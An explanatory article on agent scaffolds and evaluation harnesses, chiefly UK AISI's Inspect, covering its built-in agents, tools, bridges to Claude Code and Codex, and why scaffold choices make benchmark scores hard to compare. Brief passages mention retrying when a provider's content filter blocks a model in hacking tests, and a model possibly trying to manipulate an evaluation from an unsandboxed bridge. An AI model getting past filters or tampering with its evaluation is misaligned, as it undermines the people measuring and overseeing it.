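# Agent scaffolds in AI evaluation harnesses: built-in agents, outside agents and the comparability of results

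## Why an agent's score depends on more than its model

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act over many steps, for example by running commands, reading files or searching the web. Companies, government institutes and academic groups test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and often publish the result under the model's name alone. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, list five parts that together produce the score: the model, the scaffold (the code around the model), the environment in which the agent works, the rule for stopping, and the grader. Their work began with two reports whose scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from real Python projects. The reports had used different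 scaffolds, and an afternoon spent studying them and the benchmark's code did not settle which score to cite.

### One task from start to score

An evaluation harness is the software that loads the test tasks, runs an agent on them, scores the outcome and keeps the log. *Agent Basics*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's harness, Inspect, gives a small example. The task is a capture-the-flag puzzle, a common computer security exercise in which the agent has to find a secret string, the flag, somewhere on an Ubuntu Linux machine. Inspect reads the puzzle from a file and starts a sandbox, an isolated container where the agent's commands can run without affecting the computer outside it.

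The scaffold then sends the model an opening message that explains the game, names two tools (one for shell commands, one for Python code) and tells the model to reason before it acts. The model only turns text into more text. It cannot run a command, and it keeps no memory between calls, a point that opens the glossary in Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). To list the files in a directory, for example, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its input. The scaffold carries out the request in the sandbox, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. It returns error messages the same way, since the model may be able to recover from them. If the model stops making tool calls before it has submitted an answer, the scaffold sends a message urging it to continue.

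The model submits a candidate flag by calling a tool named submit(), and the scorer (also called the grader) checks it against the right answer. In this example, the model gets three attempts, the conversation can have up to 30 messages, and each command can run for up to 180 seconds. Many evaluations also set a token budget, which limits how many tokens (word fragments) the model may read and write during the task. When the run ends, Inspect records the score and stores the transcript.

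Any of these choices can change the score while the model stays the same. An agent allowed one attempt instead of three will fail some puzzles it would otherwise have solved. METR (2024), a group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, described agents that check each step so carefully that they run out of tokens before they finish. A larger token budget might let some of those runs finish. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, reports that switching scaffolds changes results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. The score can also depend on parts outside the scaffold, such as the programming interface to the model. Epoch AI cites the developer MiniMax, which reported a 23-point difference between two interfaces to its model on tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark.

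### The ReAct loop and the names of the parts

The cycle in the example (reason, act, read the result, repeat) is called ReAct. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced it at a time when researchers mostly studied reasoning and acting separately. The paper treats a thought as one more kind of action. A thought adds text that the model reads on its next step, such as a plan or a note that a search has failed, but it doesn't change the environment or return a result.

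The ReAct paper tested PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time. The model was given a few worked examples and three commands for using Wikipedia: search for a page, look up a string on it, and finish with an answer. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on two or more Wikipedia passages, PaLM got 25.7% right when it acted without writing out thoughts and 27.4% when it did both, as ReAct requires. Reasoning without lookups scored slightly higher, at 29.4%. The best variant scored 35.1%. It ran ReAct first and, if that gave no answer within seven steps, took a majority vote among 21 attempts at pure reasoning. The same unchanged model therefore got four different scores in the paper that introduced ReAct. Inspect's current built-in agent, react(), follows the same loop, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent*.

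Writers on agents disagree about what to call the code around the model. After ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, a co-author of the Hugging Face glossary asked publicly why the explanations of "harness" and "scaffold" given at the conference had not converged. de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, traces "harness" from the tack of a draught horse to software testing and then to machine learning, where it first meant the software that runs a benchmark and later also the layer that turns a model into an agent. Some writers use "scaffold" only for what exists before a run, such as the system prompt and the tool definitions, and "harness" for the code that drives the run. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) abandons that distinction because in practice the prompt and tools keep changing while the agent runs. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026),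 in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, say in a footnote that the current literature treats "scaffold", "harness" and even "agent" as synonyms.

From here on, "scaffold" means the code that builds the model's prompt, offers it tools, carries out its tool calls, manages its context and decides when to stop, even where a source calls that code a harness. A built-in agent is a scaffold that comes with the evaluation harness, and an outside agent is a scaffold from elsewhere, often a product such as the coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex CLI, from OpenAI.

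### What a score can measure

Evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold working together, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Hardy and colleagues pose a choice between two aims: measuring the complete system as people will use it, or measuring only the differences that come from the model. Safety testing has another aim, which is to find out the most a model could do when used skillfully.

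People who want to compare models usually hold the scaffold fixed. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent usually enough for this, and warns that customizing the scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, suggests that evaluators standardize what agents may use and do for each benchmark. The results then describe how models perform in that one scaffold, which can still favor a model whose developer trained it on very similar tools.

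A single fixed scaffold is poorly suited to judging whether a model could help with a cyberattack, since a low score might only reflect a weak scaffold. In such evaluations, the scaffold is part of elicitation, the effort to get a model's best possible performance. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists agent scaffolds among the techniques and cites research in which the possible gains are comparable to those from a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. METR advised evaluators with several versions of a scaffold to use the highest-scoring one and to fix "spurious" failures, such as a bug in the agent's code that cuts off the task instructions. It also advised doing most of this work on a separate development set to limit tuning to the test. METR presented the procedure as informed guesswork and had not yet used it in a full evaluation.

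Under such a procedure, the scaffold may differ from model to model, and the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. METR wanted evaluators to declare that they knew of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Evaluators can't honestly claim much more than that, because another team may later find a better scaffold.

A company choosing a coding assistant wants to know how the product performs as its developer ships it. The right choice is then the native scaffold, which the model's developer supplies and tunes, with its default settings and its faults. The score holds only for the version tested. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from the spring of 2026 to three changes in the company's products. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code. On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's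 earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour. On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies. One evaluation of prompt changes of this kind showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic had undone all three changes by April 20. None of them affected the API, through which outside software reaches the models directly, so a test of the same models in a fixed outside scaffold would not have detected them.

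European rules call for more than one of these measurements. The EU's code for the most capable general-purpose models, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines elicitation as technical work that allows an accurate measurement of the full range of capabilities a model can likely attain. The summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) adds that elicitation methods, including scaffolding, must match both the capabilities of potential misusers and the context in which the developer expects people to use the model. A skilled attacker and an ordinary customer are unlikely to use the same scaffold, so a developer may well need two evaluations to meet both requirements.

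### Two models in two scaffolds

The choice of scaffold matters more for a comparison when a scaffold helps some models more than others. The following example uses invented scores, in percent of tasks solved, for two models, A and B, and two scaffolds.

| Invented scores | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 70 |
| Model B | 50 | 60 |

Model A leads model B by ten points in either scaffold, and moving from scaffold 1 to scaffold 2 adds ten points to both models. This uniform shift is a scaffold main effect. It doesn't change the ranking when both models run in the same scaffold, because it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. But if one laboratory tests A in scaffold 1 and another tests B in scaffold 2, both publish a score of 60, and a reader concludes that the models are equally good, even though neither laboratory has made a mistake. If the laboratories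 had picked the opposite scaffolds, the reader would have seen 70 for A and 50 for B, which is twice the lead A has when both models run in the same scaffold.

Even when a study runs every model with the same scaffold, its results don't establish how good A is in absolute terms. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 65 or more, A would need them when tested with scaffold 2 but not with scaffold 1.

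Now let scaffold 2 suit B much better than A.

| Invented scores | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 62 |
| Model B | 50 | 66 |

Model A scores 60 in scaffold 1 and 62 in scaffold 2, while model B scores 50 and 66, so A leads by ten points in the first scaffold and B leads by four in the second. Scaffold 2 adds nine points on average, which is its main effect, but A gains only 2 and B gains 16. The part of a scaffold's effect that differs between models is the interaction, which is 14 points here when measured as the difference between the two gains. An interaction need not reverse a ranking. If B had reached only 60 in scaffold 2, it would have gained eight points more than A and still come second. With B at 66, two careful studies that each ran both models in the same scaffold, one using scaffold 1 and the other scaffold 2, would produce different winners, and each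 result would be correct for the scaffold used.

Hardy and colleagues count the fit between model and scaffold as signal when someone is choosing a system to deploy, and as error when someone is ranking models independently of their scaffolds. A buyer who can use model B in scaffold 2 may choose that combination for its score of 66.

To tell a main effect from an interaction, researchers need a factorial design, which runs every chosen model in every chosen scaffold on the same tasks. Suppose model A scores 60 in scaffold 1 and 62 in scaffold 2, while model B scores 50 and 66. Researchers who hadn't tested B in scaffold 2 would naturally guess 52, because A gained two points there, and their guess would be 14 points too low. A reader who compares two developers' announcements, each based on the developer's own scaffold, has only two of the four scores. The difference between those scores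 mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the scaffold, and no calculation can separate the two.

Even with the full design, chance affects the scores. If each of the four scores came from a single run on 100 tasks, its standard error would be about five points. The interaction combines all four scores, so its standard error would be about ten points if the runs were independent. A 14-point interaction would then be rather weak evidence that scaffold 2 favours B at all.

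Scores from two studies are comparable only if both studies used the same scaffold, in the same version and with the same tools and limits. Using one scaffold for every model within a single study is not enough. Reproducible results are not enough either. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* takes reproducibility to mean that others can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and evaluation conditions. The two laboratories that both reported 60 could each repeat their run perfectly, and comparing their scores could still mislead a reader.

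Published papers seldom describe their runs in enough detail to check. Moghadasi and Ghaderi rated eight agent-benchmark papers on how fully they disclosed their runs, and the average was 0.38 out of 1. A single auditor did the scoring, so another might reach a somewhat different figure. None of the eight papers identified the exact container image of its test environment. Moghadasi and Ghaderi use the term "harness drift" for results on the same benchmark that come from different scaffolds, neither of which is precisely specified. In the ten-point discrepancy that prompted their audit, one report had used the official agent loop, but the maintainers had since retagged it, so it was no longer obvious which version the report had used.

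## Inspect's built-in agent and its standard tools

Inspect is an open-source evaluation harness that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) develops with Meridian Labs. It comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations. According to UK AISI's *Inspect*, each evaluation combines a dataset of test items, a solver that produces an answer for each item and a scorer that grades the answers.

In Inspect, the scaffold serves as the solver. The solver can be a single model call for a quiz question or an agent for a task with many steps. Inspect's built-in general-purpose agent is react(). UK AISI's reference lists thirteen parameters for the function, all with default values. Two papers can therefore both report using react() even though their agents were rather different.

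### How react() runs a task

The system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the conversation, has several layers. One is the researcher's own text, such as a sentence saying that the model is playing capture the flag. Another is a default instruction to reason before acting and to call submit() once the model has an answer. Inspect adds a further layer only when several agents can hand the conversation to one another. A researcher who supplies a plain string keeps the default layers, often without having read them, and has to switch each one off explicitly to remove it.

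The agent's default prompt changes between versions. In May 2026, the prompt in the UK AI Security Institute's *ReAct Agent* included a reminder that the model could always send more messages with further tool calls. By November, an instruction to make independent tool calls together in one response, such as reading several files at once, had replaced it. A model that follows the newer instruction needs fewer messages for the same work, so it may get further under a fixed message limit.

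The react() agent runs the ReAct loop, which normally ends when the model calls submit(). Some other versions of the loop end as soon as the model replies without a tool call, so they can end a run by accident when a model announces a call but fails to make it. When a reply contains no tool call, react() instead sends a message that begins "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement" and reminds the model to submit if it has finished. Researchers can reword this message or write a function that decides after every step whether to continue. They can also turn submit() off, in which case the run ends at the first reply without a tool call.

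Models often write some text alongside their call to submit(), and by default react() appends the submitted answer to that text. A scorer that only checks whether the output contains the right string can then mark a wrong answer correct because the right one appears in the surrounding text. Setting submit()'s answer_only option passes on only the submitted answer.

The model gets one submission by default. If the researcher allows more, react() runs the task's own scorer on each submission and treats anything below full marks as wrong. After a wrong submission, the model receives a message saying so and continues in the same conversation.

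A provider's content filter sometimes blocks a model's reply, which is a particular problem in tests of hacking skills. Retrying can work when the request is close to the filter's threshold, but react() retries only if the researcher sets a number of attempts. Once the retries run out, the agent stops and Inspect scores its work so far. The fail_on_refusal option instead records an error rather than a low score. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks and the filter blocks 20 of the others. If the blocked tasks count as failures, the model scores 60%. If they count as errors and the researcher lets the evaluation continue past them, they are excluded from the average and the model scores 75%.

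A long run can also fill the context window, the amount of text the model can process at once. By default, react() then stops, but with automatic truncation it shortens the conversation by roughly 30% and continues. Compaction is an alternative that changes only the input sent to the model, while the agent keeps the full history. It can clear all but the latest few tool results or replace earlier parts of the conversation with a summary. Messages removed by truncation no longer count toward the message limit, so a run may never reach it. The UK AI Security Institute suggests using a time or token limit with truncation.

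### A capture-the-flag run

The invented run below has the same two tools, three attempts and 30-message limit as the earlier example. The system prompt gives the flag format, picoCTF{...}, and according to the puzzle text, there is a flag somewhere in the directory /challenge.

1. The model calls bash with `cd /challenge && ls`. The sandbox returns two file names, notes.txt and backup.zip.
2. The model calls bash with `cat notes.txt` and gets an error, because each bash call starts in a fresh shell, which is no longer in /challenge.
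3. The model repeats the command with the full path. The file contains one line of Base64, a common way of writing data as plain letters and digits.
4. The model writes that it will now decode the line, but makes no tool call. The scaffold sends its message urging the model to proceed.
5. The model decodes the line with Python and gets picoCTF{old_backup}.
6. The model submits this flag. It is a decoy, so the scorer rejects it and the scaffold tells the model that the answer is wrong.
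7. The model unpacks backup.zip, finds a second flag inside and submits it. The scorer accepts it and the run ends.

If the model had been allowed only one attempt, the run would have failed at step 6. Without submit(), the run would have ended at step 4, before the model had given any answer. The model would not have needed step 3 if the shell kept its working directory between calls.

### What a pass rate means with several attempts

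If a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on its first submission and the same independent chance on each retry, it would solve about 66% of tasks within three attempts (1 − 0.7³). Real attempts aren't independent, because the model can learn from a rejection, while a model that has misunderstood the task may well fail all three times.

The effect of extra attempts also depends on how easy the answer is to guess. On a question with four options, random guessing scores 25% with one attempt and 75% with three, provided the model never repeats a rejected option. A long flag is practically impossible to guess, so extra attempts on capture-the-flag puzzles mainly help a model that has submitted a decoy or miscopied the flag.

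With one attempt, the pass rate measures how often the model's answer is correct when it decides that it has finished. With three, it also counts tasks that the model solves after reliable feedback that an earlier answer was wrong. The UK AI Security Institute defends repeated attempts with the example of an engineer who tries several fixes for a bug and runs the tests after each. This defense is fair for tasks that come with a ready check, but much less so for a research question whose answer nobody knows yet.

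Giving a model three attempts in one run differs from giving it three separate runs and counting any success, because within one run the model sees feedback from earlier attempts and all the attempts share one message limit. A model that tends to submit too early probably gains more from extra attempts than a cautious one, so the number of attempts could change how two models rank as well as their scores.

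### The standard tools

react() itself supplies only one tool, submit(). The researcher chooses the rest, usually from the list in the UK AI Security Institute's *Standard Tools*.

The bash tool runs shell commands in the sandbox. Files persist between calls, but the working directory and variables do not. The tool has a background option for long jobs, which only adds advice to the tool's description to start the job as a separate process and check on it later. The option does not change how commands run.

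The bash_session tool keeps one shell open, so the directory and variables carry over between calls, and the model can respond to a password prompt. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.tool*, the tool waits 30 seconds for output by default and then returns an empty string, so the model may have to call it again to see the result of a slow command. A model could mistake the empty string for a failure.

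The python tool runs Python code in the sandbox, and the model should print any output it needs to see. Safety's *Inspect-ai*, a page on a site that checks Python packages for security flaws, reproduces the release notes for version 0.3.40. They record a change to the prompt that stresses the need to print, evidently because models were failing to do so. The separate code_execution tool runs code on the model provider's own servers, where the provider offers this. This tool doesn't keep files between calls, so it suits calculations better than long tasks.

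The text_editor tool lets the model view, create and change files. Its format follows a tool that Anthropic defined for Claude. Any model that can call tools can use it, but Claude models receive Anthropic's native definition. CAISI's warning about standard scaffolds that resemble one developer's training tools seems to apply here, although the documentation includes no measurement of the advantage to Claude models.

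The computer tool gives the model a Linux desktop, which it sees through screenshots and operates with a mouse and keyboard. By default, the model sees only the latest screenshot. For models trained in computer use, Inspect again uses the provider's native tool definition, which can differ even between models in the same family. Several recent Claude models can send a batch of actions in one turn, and Inspect skips the rest of the batch if one fails. Older Claude models use an earlier version of the tool.

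Inspect also used to have a dedicated browser tool, web_browser(), which let a model open pages and, unless the researcher disabled this, click, type and submit forms. The UK AI Security Institute still documented it in June 2026, but by November it was no longer on the list of standard tools. A model can still browse with the computer tool, whose desktop includes Firefox, but it has to work from screenshots and use mouse clicks. To repeat an older study that used web_browser(), it is probably best to start from the version of Inspect that the study used.

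### Web search under one name

By default, web_search() uses the model provider's own search service. OpenAI models search through OpenAI and Claude models through Anthropic, and Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok, Mistral and Perplexity also have their own services. The task's code looks the same for all of them, so a reader can't tell from it that the models may have received quite different search results.

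A researcher can give every model the same search service by naming an outside provider, such as Tavily, Exa or Google's Programmable Search Engine. The setting `web_search("tavily")` sends all searches to Tavily. The setting `web_search(["openai", "tavily"])` lets OpenAI models use OpenAI's search and sends other models' searches to Tavily.

Some differences remain even with an outside search service. With Google's, the model under test judges by default which results are relevant. With Inspect's Exa option, an Exa language model writes an answer from what it finds, so the model under test does less of the reading and summarizing.

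Search tools also differ between generations of a company's models. The UK AI Security Institute notes that Claude 4.6 and later normally use a newer version of Anthropic's search tool, which filters results dynamically. Gemini 3 models can combine Google's built-in search with other tools, but Gemini 2 models can't, and Inspect raises an error if a researcher tries it. A study that follows one company's models over time may therefore record an improvement in the search tool as an improvement in the model. This may not matter to a buyer who will use the model with its provider's search.

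### Limits, output and versions

Inspect's react() agent has no message limit parameter, unlike its predecessor, basic_agent(). The task or the person running it sets the limit instead. UK AISI advised users of basic_agent() to always set a message limit in case the model got stuck in a loop. If neither the researcher nor the task set one, basic_agent() defaulted to 50 messages.

Inspect also cuts long tool output before passing it to the model. Version 0.3.31 introduced the setting for this, max_tool_output, with a default of 16 kilobytes, according to the release notes on Safety. Under that default, a model that prints a one-megabyte log gets back less than 2% of it. This favors models that search a file for the relevant lines over models that print the whole file. A higher limit would presumably narrow the gap but fill the context window sooner.

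Researchers need to record the Inspect version as well as all of these settings. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) lists eleven releases in October 2026. Since October 6, Inspect has not sent a model call if the run has already reached its token or cost limit. On October 9, UK AISI changed the order of text and images in some prompts and warned that baselines may shift when researchers rerun those evaluations. On October 19, it fixed a bug that had made Gemini 2.5 Pro repeat tool calls after receiving a result. A bug like this creates an interaction, because it can lower one model's score without affecting the others.

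### Why a simple loop is the baseline

The UK AI Security Institute gives two reasons for measuring more complex agents against react(). ReAct is the most common design in agent frameworks, and it is surprisingly hard to tune an agent by hand to do better across a varied set of tasks.

UK AISI claimed that basic_agent(), which ran much the same loop as react(), offered a sound basis for comparing the "native" abilities of models over time and across providers. "Native" is too strong. A thin scaffold leaves most of the planning to the model, but the model still depends on the scaffold's prompt, tools and reminder to continue. For example, a model that often fails to make tool calls looks better in react() than in a loop that stops the first time this happens.

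The newer built-in agent, deepagent(), is for longer tasks, on which react() can lose track of earlier work. It copies patterns from Claude Code, Codex CLI and similar products. The main agent can delegate work to three kinds of subagent, for research, planning and general work. Each subagent starts with an empty conversation and returns only its report, which keeps the main agent's context short. The agent also has a memory tool for notes, a to-do list and a longer system prompt about when to use each. In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Deep Agent* described deepagent() as available only in the development version, but regular releases now include it.

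| Default setting | react() | deepagent() |
|---|---|---|
| Scored submissions | 1 | 1 |
| Retries after a refusal | none | 3 |
| When the context fills | the run stops | automatic compaction |
| Memory tool and to-do list | only if the researcher adds them | included |
| Subagents | none | three kinds |

A study that replaces react() with deepagent() changes all of these at once, apart from the number of submissions. If the score rises on a security benchmark, the cause could be better planning or just the three retries after each refusal. The researcher would have to give react() the same retries to find out. Automatic compaction also varies by provider. It uses the provider's own method where there is one and falls back on a summary elsewhere. The documentation also suggests a cheaper model for the research subagent, but the score then reflects the performance of both models.

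The UK AI Security Institute reports no performance differences between react(), deepagent() and Claude Code run inside Inspect on shorter but still difficult benchmarks, such as Cybench (security puzzles) and Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks). It gives no scores and names no models, so there could still be gaps of a few points, or gaps that appear only with some models. It advises using deepagent() only for tasks that are likely to benefit, and running react() alongside it as a check.

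### Changing the solver from the command line

The solver is separate from the dataset and the scorer, so a researcher can replace it without editing the task. The commands below run a set of capture-the-flag puzzles with the task's own agent, and then with a person instead.

```
inspect eval inspect_evals/gdm_intercode_ctf --model openai/gpt-6-luna
inspect eval inspect_evals/gdm_intercode_ctf --solver human_cli
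```

The person works in the same sandbox at an ordinary terminal, and the same scorer checks the answer. A researcher can replace the solver with another agent in the same way, including an outside one such as Claude Code, which connects to the model through a bridge.

Replacing the solver leaves the rest of the task unchanged only if the dataset contains the full instructions. The UK AI Security Institute warns that many tasks keep some of them in their default solver, and its developers had to rewrite these puzzles before people could attempt them. In the invented run above, react()'s system prompt described the flag's format. With a different solver, the model would receive the puzzle without that description, and it would lose the three attempts and the choice of tools unless the new solver supplied them. Its score might fall even if the new scaffold were better.

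## How a bridge runs Claude Code or Codex inside a harness

A researcher who replaces react() with Claude Code lets a finished program run the whole agent loop. Claude Code has its own prompt, tools and stopping rule, and it normally calls a Claude model over the internet. The researcher may want to test another company's model, keep the sandbox offline and still get the usual log. A bridge allows this without changing the program, by intercepting its model calls and sending them to the model under test.

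UK AISI's *Agent Bridge* describes Inspect's two bridges. Programs that run inside the sandbox, such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, use sandbox_agent_bridge(), and agents written in Python use agent_bridge().

### One request through the sandbox bridge

Coding agents usually let users change the web address that model calls are sent to. The sandbox bridge starts a proxy, a small relay server, inside the sandbox, and the researcher changes this address so that the agent sends its calls to the proxy instead of to Anthropic's or OpenAI's servers.

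Suppose a researcher gives the earlier capture-the-flag puzzle to Claude Code, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as the model under test.

1. Claude Code starts in the sandbox with the puzzle as its prompt. It builds a request in Anthropic's format, containing its own system prompt, descriptions of its tools and the puzzle, and sends it to the proxy.
2. The proxy relays the request to Inspect on the host, the computer that runs the evaluation. The sandbox needs no internet connection for this, and the access keys for the model stay on the host.
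3. Inspect removes some of the agent's settings and sends the request to GPT-6 Luna in OpenAI's format.
4. GPT-6 Luna replies with a tool call that lists the files in /challenge. Inspect logs the reply and returns it through the proxy in Anthropic's format.
5. Claude Code runs the command with its own shell tool, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the proxy.
6. The cycle repeats until Claude Code stops. Inspect then passes the result to the scorer.

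According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect SWE*, every model call goes through Inspect, so token limits, time limits and logs work as they do for other agents. But Inspect doesn't run Claude Code's tools. In step 5, Inspect receives the command's output only in Claude Code's next request. The log of an outside agent's tool use therefore depends on what the agent reports, whereas the harness runs and records a built-in agent's tool calls. For the same reason, Inspect's 16-kilobyte limit on tool output doesn't apply to Claude Code's tools, which have whatever limits Anthropic set.

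Python agents don't need a proxy. Researchers often build them with libraries such as LangChain, Pydantic AI or the OpenAI Agents SDK, which call models through the vendors' Python packages. Inside agent_bridge(), a call to a model named "inspect" goes to the model under test. The agent can also call other models by putting "inspect/" before their full names.

This setup is simple, but the agent runs in the same process as Inspect, so its tools can read the host's files and use its network. UK AISI advises against agent_bridge() for any model that might try to manipulate the evaluation, such as a model without safeguards taking a hacking test.

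### Translation between vendors' formats

Claude Code can work with GPT-6 Luna only because the bridge translates between Anthropic's format and OpenAI's. Another evaluation harness, EvalScope, translates every supported agent's format into Chat Completions, an older OpenAI format that many companies' models accept. According to EvalScope's *External Agent Bridge Mode*, Claude Code uses Anthropic's Messages format, Codex and OpenCode (an open-source coding agent) use OpenAI's Responses format, and Gemini CLI uses Google's. Because EvalScope handles the translation, a developer can test its own fine-tuned model in Claude Code without adding support for Anthropic's format.

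EvalScope's smallest example runs the model qwen-plus in Claude Code on three problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. For SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of code repairs, EvalScope takes the agent's changes to the project's files as its answer, so the agent doesn't need to call anything like submit().

Translation can lose information, and the UK AI Security Institute's changelog for Inspect records some cases. OpenAI's models can return their reasoning in encrypted form, which the agent sends back with its next request. A fix on June 6, 2026 made the bridge preserve this reasoning. A model that loses it may have to repeat that reasoning, much as Claude models did under the Claude Code bug of March 2026. Another fix, on September 2, kept the blocks of an Anthropic-format system prompt separate, because the API had been silently discarding some of the instructions.

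Faults like these can look like a poor fit between model and scaffold. Neither bridge's documentation compares scores with and without translation, so it's hard to say how much the remaining losses matter. The safest check is probably to run a model in its native scaffold twice, once through the bridge and once directly.

A bridge can also fail because the agent bypasses it. If a researcher's computer is logged in to a Claude account, Claude Code may use that login and ignore the proxy's address. A Claude model would then solve the tasks while the results appeared under qwen-plus's name. EvalScope prevents this by default by giving Claude Code a fresh home directory with no stored login, but a researcher can override the directory to reuse existing settings. If a run has answers but no model calls in its log, the agent may have bypassed the bridge.

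### What Inspect's bridge changes by default

Claude Code sends requests with settings meant for Claude models. These can include the temperature (how random the model's choice of words is), the maximum length of a reply and the level of reasoning effort. By default, both of Inspect's bridges drop these settings and use the researcher's own configuration, with the model provider's defaults filling any gaps. UK AISI explains that values chosen for one model can be wrong for another. For example, a low limit on reply length can make a request fail if the other model has reasoning turned on.

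The bridges always pass on the system prompt, the tools, the required output format, the random seed and any strings that should end a reply. UK AISI treats these as expressing what the agent is trying to do.

The sandbox bridge also overrides the agent's choice of model. Claude Code makes some background calls to a smaller Claude model, and by default the bridge sends these to the model under test, so other models don't affect the score. This may also raise the cost of a run, and the background work may be better or worse than in the ordinary product. Inspect warns once about each unfamiliar model name and logs the name the agent requested.

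Some tools, chiefly web search, page fetching and code execution, run on the model provider's servers rather than in the sandbox. An agent in an offline sandbox could therefore still use web search to find a published solution to the puzzle. To prevent this, the sandbox bridge withholds these tools unless the researcher grants them, and it logs a warning when an agent requests one. Without the warning, someone reading the log couldn't tell whether the agent lacked web search or just didn't use it. The in-process bridge doesn't withhold these tools, since its agents can already use the host's network.

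The sandbox bridge also drops most of the agent's request headers, the extra fields attached to a web request. One of these headers turns on Anthropic's experimental features, so an agent may lose features that its ordinary users have. The researcher can restore these features by listing each one. On both bridges, the evaluation's configuration, not the agent's, sets the service tier and which websites a provider's search tool may visit.

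These defaults are recent. A study from May 2026 and one from November could have run the same version of Claude Code with the same model and still have sent that model different requests. The UK AI Security Institute's changelog dates the main changes and two serious faults:

| Inspect release in 2026 | Change to the bridge |
|---|---|
| 0.3.236, June 6 | Stops forwarding the agent's temperature, token limit and reasoning effort |
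| 0.3.251, July 29 | Passes on tools that Codex declares in a new way for newer OpenAI models, which had received no tools |
| 0.3.255, August 9 | Withholds web search and code execution on the provider's servers |
| 0.3.264, September 16 | Fixes a fault that made agents using the Responses format stall after one turn |
| 0.3.277, October 6 | Sends calls for unknown models to the model under test |

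The July fault is an extreme example of an interaction between model and scaffold. Newer OpenAI models got no tools in Codex, their native scaffold, while older models apparently got theirs. A researcher would probably notice a model that never used a tool, but smaller faults, such as a lost instruction in the system prompt, could easily go unnoticed in a published score.

### How close the result is to the product

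With these defaults, Claude Code still performs all the functions of a scaffold, which is enough to compare several models in one scaffold. Dropping the agent's settings arguably makes the comparison fairer, because no model runs with values that Anthropic chose for Claude.

A company that wants to know how Claude Code performs for its customers needs an evaluation that includes more of the product. Under the bridge's current defaults, the results would not reflect a change like Anthropic's cut to the default reasoning effort in March 2026, because the agent's effort setting never reaches the model. They would reflect a change like the line about shorter replies added to the system prompt in April, because the bridge passes on the system prompt.

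Researchers can restore much of the product's behavior. The example below does so for a Claude model in Claude Code.

```
async with sandbox_agent_bridge(
    state,
    forward_generation_config=True,
    model_aliases={
        "claude-haiku-5-5": get_model("anthropic/claude-haiku-5-5")
    },
    web_search=True,
) as bridge:
    ...
```

The first option, forward_generation_config, passes on the agent's temperature, token limit and reasoning effort. Values in the researcher's model configuration take precedence, so a temperature set for the whole evaluation would override Claude Code's. The model_aliases option sends background calls for Claude Haiku 5.5 to that model instead of the model under test. The alias must exactly match the name the agent sends, which the researcher can find in Inspect's warning. With web_search=True, the agent can use the provider's own search.

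Even then, some differences remain. Claude Code runs in its unattended mode, usually with its permission prompts turned off, so nobody approves commands, answers questions or stops the agent when it takes a wrong approach. Experimental features stay off unless the researcher forwards their headers. The result is fairly close to what a company would get from running Claude Code in an automated pipeline, but less close to what a programmer would get from using it interactively.

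The right settings are harder to choose for a factorial design. Suppose a study runs Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna in both Claude Code and Codex CLI. If the bridge forwards the agents' settings, each model gets settings tuned for it in its native scaffold and settings tuned for a competing model in the other. If the bridge drops them, the native pairs lose some of the tuning that a buyer would pay for. The choice could therefore change the size of the interaction between model and scaffold, which the study is meant to measure. Running the two native pairs with and without the forwarded settings would show how much the choice matters, but it would require two extra sets of runs.

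Aliases raise a similar problem. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 normally uses a smaller Claude model for background work, but Claude Code with GPT-6 Luna has no standard background model. The researcher could use GPT-6 Luna for everything, pick a smaller OpenAI model or keep the Claude model. Keeping the Claude model would make part of the GPT score depend on Claude.

### Bridged tools

Some tools have to run on the host, such as one that searches a database the sandbox can't reach. Inspect can offer such a tool to an outside agent as a bridged tool. It appears to the agent as a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. When the agent calls the tool, Inspect runs it on the host and returns the result. Inspect can therefore record the calls directly, and its log has listed them as tool events since October 21, 2026.

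Bridged tools allow a study to give react() and Claude Code the same database search, though each agent keeps its other tools. Until October 6, Inspect didn't truncate the output of bridged tools, so an outside agent could read the whole result of a long database query, while react() got only part of it.

Inspect runs a bridged tool only if the model under test requested that exact call, and only once per request. This stops other code in the sandbox from using the tool without the model's involvement. It also means Inspect refuses a call that the agent automatically repeats after a connection failure. The agent has to report the error to the model, which can then request the call again.

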